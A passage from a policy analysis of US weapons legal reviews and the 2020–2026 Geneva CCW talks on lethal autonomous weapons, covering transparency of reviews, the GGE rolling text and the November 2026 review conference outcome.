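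The proposal on sharing mentions security and commercial restrictions but not the confidentiality of legal advice, which is the only one of the department's 2017 reasons that covers every review. A government could still rely on that reason, because the phrase "where appropriate" is broad enough to allow it. The word "or" also lets a state follow the proposal by sharing its practices while keeping all its reviews confidential, and the United States already publishes its practices. Similar wording later appeared in the rolling text, the GGE chair's draft of elements for a possible agreement.

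### Whether outsiders should see the findings

Critics say good practices are not enough because nobody outside the government can check whether reviewers follow them. The group Article 36 argued this in its 2016 briefing. It said that fewer than thirty states were known to have review procedures and that little was known about how many of them worked. Other states also have no formal way to object to a review. The group therefore thought it would be very difficult to tell whether an effort to spread good practices had succeeded.

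It also warned that states could reach different conclusions about similar weapons. Some consider human rights law in their reviews, for example, while the United States generally does not. Even when lawyers do their work properly, an American reviewer may approve an expanding bullet that a reviewer in a country bound by the 1899 declaration would have to reject for use in a war the declaration covers. Publication lets other governments see this disagreement, but only a common rule or a change in one country's legal position could resolve it.

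Findings can stay confidential because the law does not require states to publish them. The group Article 36 accepts this, and notes that states consider confidentiality important for keeping a military advantage. The Red Cross's guide to weapons reviews is advice and cannot create a duty to publish. Article 36 said that the Red Cross recommends that states consider sharing information when a weapon fails a review, but that there was no evidence any state had done so.

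That recommendation asks for relatively little, because a government gives up less by disclosing the faults of a weapon it will not use. Disclosure could also stop another country from buying a similar weapon. A government might still have reasons to withhold the findings on some rejected weapons, such as those that share software with a weapon in service, but not on all of them.

The group also found a lack of evidence that national reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. This is limited evidence against the reviews, because a confidential system may leave no public trace when lawyers persuade engineers to change a design early or stop a project. The same confidentiality makes it hard for the United States to show that its reviews work.

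Governments can also share reviews privately. According to the text in the ICRC casebook, the Army's lawyers considered legal opinions from an unnamed close ally when preparing the 1988 memorandum. An ally with the right clearances could check the reasoning in an American review without revealing a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. The check would be limited, because allies often want similar weapons and may share the same assumptions.

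More openness would not satisfy the main critics. Human Rights Watch (2015) called greater transparency an important step but "not a sufficient response" to the dangers of fully autonomous weapons. According to Wareham, the Red Cross told the 2015 meeting that national reviews were no substitute for considering limits internationally. Their deeper objection is that governments that want these weapons would still decide for themselves what is acceptable.

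Human Rights Watch also made a narrower request, that states describe existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy and explain how people keep control over their targeting. The United States could meet this request more easily, because a government could answer much of it without releasing a lawyer's opinion or a classified test result. The American papers for the GGE explain how the law applies to types of weapon, including the radar-seeking missile, but they do not give outsiders a review of an actual weapon to compare with that explanation.

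## The case against a treaty and the Geneva talks, 2020 to 2026

The good practices that the United States proposed in 2020 were also its alternative to a treaty. It gave its reasons in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the GGE that September. It had "not been persuaded that a new treaty is necessary", because it considered the law of war a robust and coherent framework for these weapons. It wanted the group to settle the substance of an agreement before its legal form. It also wanted to avoid legally binding conclusions that new technology would make obsolete, and preferred formats that states could keep refining.

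### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already forbids armed forces from using inherently indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not, and requires commanders to take precautions against harming civilians. A treaty that only repeated these rules would add little.

The argument is weaker for legal reviews. If the Department of Defense is right that no treaty or custom requires the United States to conduct them, the reviews depend on directives that the department can rewrite.

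The United States could reply that a treaty duty does not guarantee reviews either. Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I, but few of them are known to have review procedures, so a new protocol with the same duty might do no better. This is a good argument against merely copying Article 36 into a new treaty, but a poor one against regular reporting, because one reason so little is known about compliance is that parties do not have to report on their reviews.

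The delegation also stressed that autonomy can help armed forces comply with the law. This is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it has little bearing on a duty to review them, because a weapon that passes review can still enter service.

### Substance before form

The delegation told the GGE that "form must follow function". This is sensible up to a point, because governments can hardly decide whether to be bound by rules that nobody has drafted. But legal form also affects what governments will agree to. A defence ministry may accept that it "should" have lawyers look at every software update but reject "shall". If negotiators leave the form until last, they may have to renegotiate the substance.

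The approach also suits a government that does not want a treaty, because it can help draft the text without committing itself to anything. The delegation had already said in 2020 that it saw no need for a treaty.

In 2023 the parties to the CCW took much the same approach. They told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group then discussed the substance in 30 days of formal meetings over three years. By September 2026 it had agreed on a set of elements, so states had much less reason to put off the question of form than in 2020.

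### Which rules would become obsolete

The best evidence for the American warning about obsolescence is the GGE's attempt to describe an autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, traces the changes in wording. A November 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology. By June 2026 the draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The version the group adopted in September refers to weapons and components "operating together".

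Sari argues that the last version of the description may cover much more. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. If the description covers everything capable of contributing to an attack, it could include equipment that is not a weapon. The group changed an important phrase twice in under two years, and a treaty would have made such changes much harder.

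A duty to conduct reviews would not become obsolete in the same way, because new technology gives lawyers more to review without removing the reason for reviewing. Article 36 contains no technical terms, so it applies to cyber weapons and recognition software without amendment. The American rule has also lasted through a succession of directives.

A duty to report would probably last too, if it covered something simple, such as how many weapons a state's lawyers had reviewed and rejected that year. More detailed rules, such as those on how to test recognition software or which updates require a new review, could be out of date within a few years. Negotiators could put them in guidance that is easier to amend.

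The American argument does apply to a reporting duty that covers only autonomous weapons. States would need a definition to know which weapons to report, and that definition might become outdated. A duty covering all new weapons would avoid this problem, but it would go well beyond the subject of the GGE's talks.

### Agreements short of a treaty

In 2022 the United States and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) proposed principles and good practices for autonomous weapons, based on existing law. In 2023 the six countries and Poland submitted draft articles. These were set out like a treaty, but their prohibitions were based on the existing law of war, and they did not create an outside body to examine national reviews.

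The State Department also launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. The declaration covers military AI in general, including software that is not a weapon. It calls for states to take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use AI lawfully. It is not binding, and the countries that endorse it do not have to submit their reviews to anyone.

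It is unclear how much the declaration still matters to the US government. In September 2026, the American delegation told other CCW parties what it wanted from future talks on autonomous weapons and did not mention the declaration.

Australia has tried the voluntary approach by convening expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. At these meetings, government experts described how their countries conduct reviews. Such meetings can help a country set up a review process, but they are less useful for checking an existing one because each government chooses what to present.

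### The rolling text

The GGE's draft treated reviews in much the same way. In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text, which he revised as the talks continued. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Box III contains prohibitions, including one on using inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons. Box IV covers what states do before they deploy a weapon and throughout its life.

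Under Box IV, states "should" conduct legal reviews to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The text encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions.

The qualification matches the one in the American commentary of 2020 but probably did not originate there. The GGE's 2019 report appears to contain similar wording, and diplomats often reuse language that others have accepted.

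The draft differs from the American proposal in two ways. It takes its legal test from Article 36, whereas American reviewers start by asking whether a weapon is illegal per se. It is also slightly less open, because it encourages states to share their practices but, unlike the American proposal, does not mention reviews of particular weapons.

The drafters' use of "must" elsewhere shows that "should" was a choice. In Box V, they wrote that governments "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war. Investigations, like reviews, are internal procedures that each government runs. The draft therefore used firmer language for investigating a possibly unlawful killing than for the review that might have prevented it. Neither word would bind any state unless states put the text into a treaty.

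### The campaigners' objection

In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to turn these measures into legal requirements. To that end, its statement to the group, *Box IV* (2026), recommends deleting the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of the box. The coalition pointed out that Article 36 already requires reviews.

Only the parties to Additional Protocol I already have a treaty duty to review new weapons, and they would gain little from a second one. A binding version of Box IV would make more difference to the United States, but only if it joined.

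The draft's second paragraph called for a review when a modification had a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The Stop Killer Robots coalition also wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively.

The American proposal of 2020 had no such threshold either, so on this point the campaigners were closer to it than the draft was. Under the draft, engineers who added a signal to the radar-seeking missile's library could decide that the change was not significant and never consult a lawyer. The drawback of the campaigners' version is that lawyers who must review every minor update may not review any of them carefully. The American proposal deals with this by calling for a more in-depth review only where the first look shows a need.

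The coalition warned that testing in realistic simulations would indicate only how simpler, more predictable weapons behave. If so, a reviewer could follow Box IV and still know little about how a more complex weapon would behave. The coalition believes that many of these complex weapons could not be under meaningful human control and should not be used.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE held its last session under the 2023 mandate in the week ending 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing as it had in 2020 that the law of war already provides a framework. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view.

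Two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to the draft. Washington formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the text. One diplomat took these requests as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegations discussed it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records two delegations speaking about legal reviews. France listed reviews of modified weapons among the elements missing from the report. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed", and wanted to keep working on that question.

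The report therefore seems to have left out the second paragraph of Box IV, at least as a rule for modified weapons. France did not list legal reviews in general as missing, which suggests that the report kept some provision on them.

The loss matters because the software in autonomous weapons can change often after approval. Surprisingly, the United States also considered the question of when to review modifications unresolved, although it had offered an answer in 2020. None of this shows that the United States asked the group to remove the passage.

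Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the group's report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The American delegation was much happier with the result and praised the new description of autonomous weapons as flexible and clear. The description is flexible, but Sari's analysis casts doubt on its clarity. He notes that sensors and other equipment in a targeting network might now require review under Article 36, and that it is unclear whether the group intended this.

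For the next stage, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their obligations, which it called a confidence-building and transparency measure. India likewise wanted the group to become a place to exchange best practices.

Austria took the opposite view at the same meeting, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. This is a direct objection to leaving reviews to each state. Voluntary exchanges address it only in part, because governments that compare their methods may find that they interpret the law differently but are not obliged to resolve the difference.

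Delegations also disagreed about how much time to give the talks. The American request for more sessions is reasonable if the remaining questions are as technical as the delegation described, but talks that continue for years also postpone a decision on binding rules. Panama, which wanted a treaty, proposed limiting meetings to five days if the new mandate resembled the old one.

### Support for binding rules

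Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to force a decision by proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, then drafted a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

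Estimates of support for binding rules vary. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The CCW has only 128 parties, some of them opposed, so the 130 must include countries outside it. A Reuters report published by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) put the number of countries in favour at around 100.

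Fewer countries, just over 70, had endorsed the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations by early September. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but voting for it did not necessarily mean supporting a treaty. By any of these counts, the United States was in a small minority on binding rules. It still got its way in the CCW because the parties decide by consensus.

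### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. It is a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Under one disputed sentence, the agreement would have mainly "clarified" or "codified" existing law and created new rules only "where necessary", which was close to the American argument of 2020.

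On Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by 3.30 a.m.

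The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work should take two years, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The Associated Press reported that there was no commitment to binding rules, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

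Løvold blames both governments for the outcome, but his account of the last hours is mostly about Russian objections, and Reuters also attributed the weaker outcome to Russia. The United States had opposed binding rules all week, but it is unclear whether it would have blocked the 2 a.m. text on its own. That text did not require a treaty either, so the United States would have given up little by accepting it.

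The decision leaves the American system of reviews unchanged. The new instrument could require states to conduct reviews, or even to report on them, but the United States can block either requirement while the talks operate by consensus. If states eventually adopt a protocol, it will bind only those that join it.

Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW's consensus rule. South Africa, South Korea, India and Russia had warned in September against moving or dividing the talks. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could require its parties to report on their legal reviews. The United States could not veto such a treaty but could decline to join it, as it did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

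Such a treaty might still affect American weapons through exports. An ally that joined and then bought an American autonomous weapon might have to report on its own review of the weapon. To review it properly, the ally would need test results that the manufacturer or the Pentagon might prefer to keep confidential.
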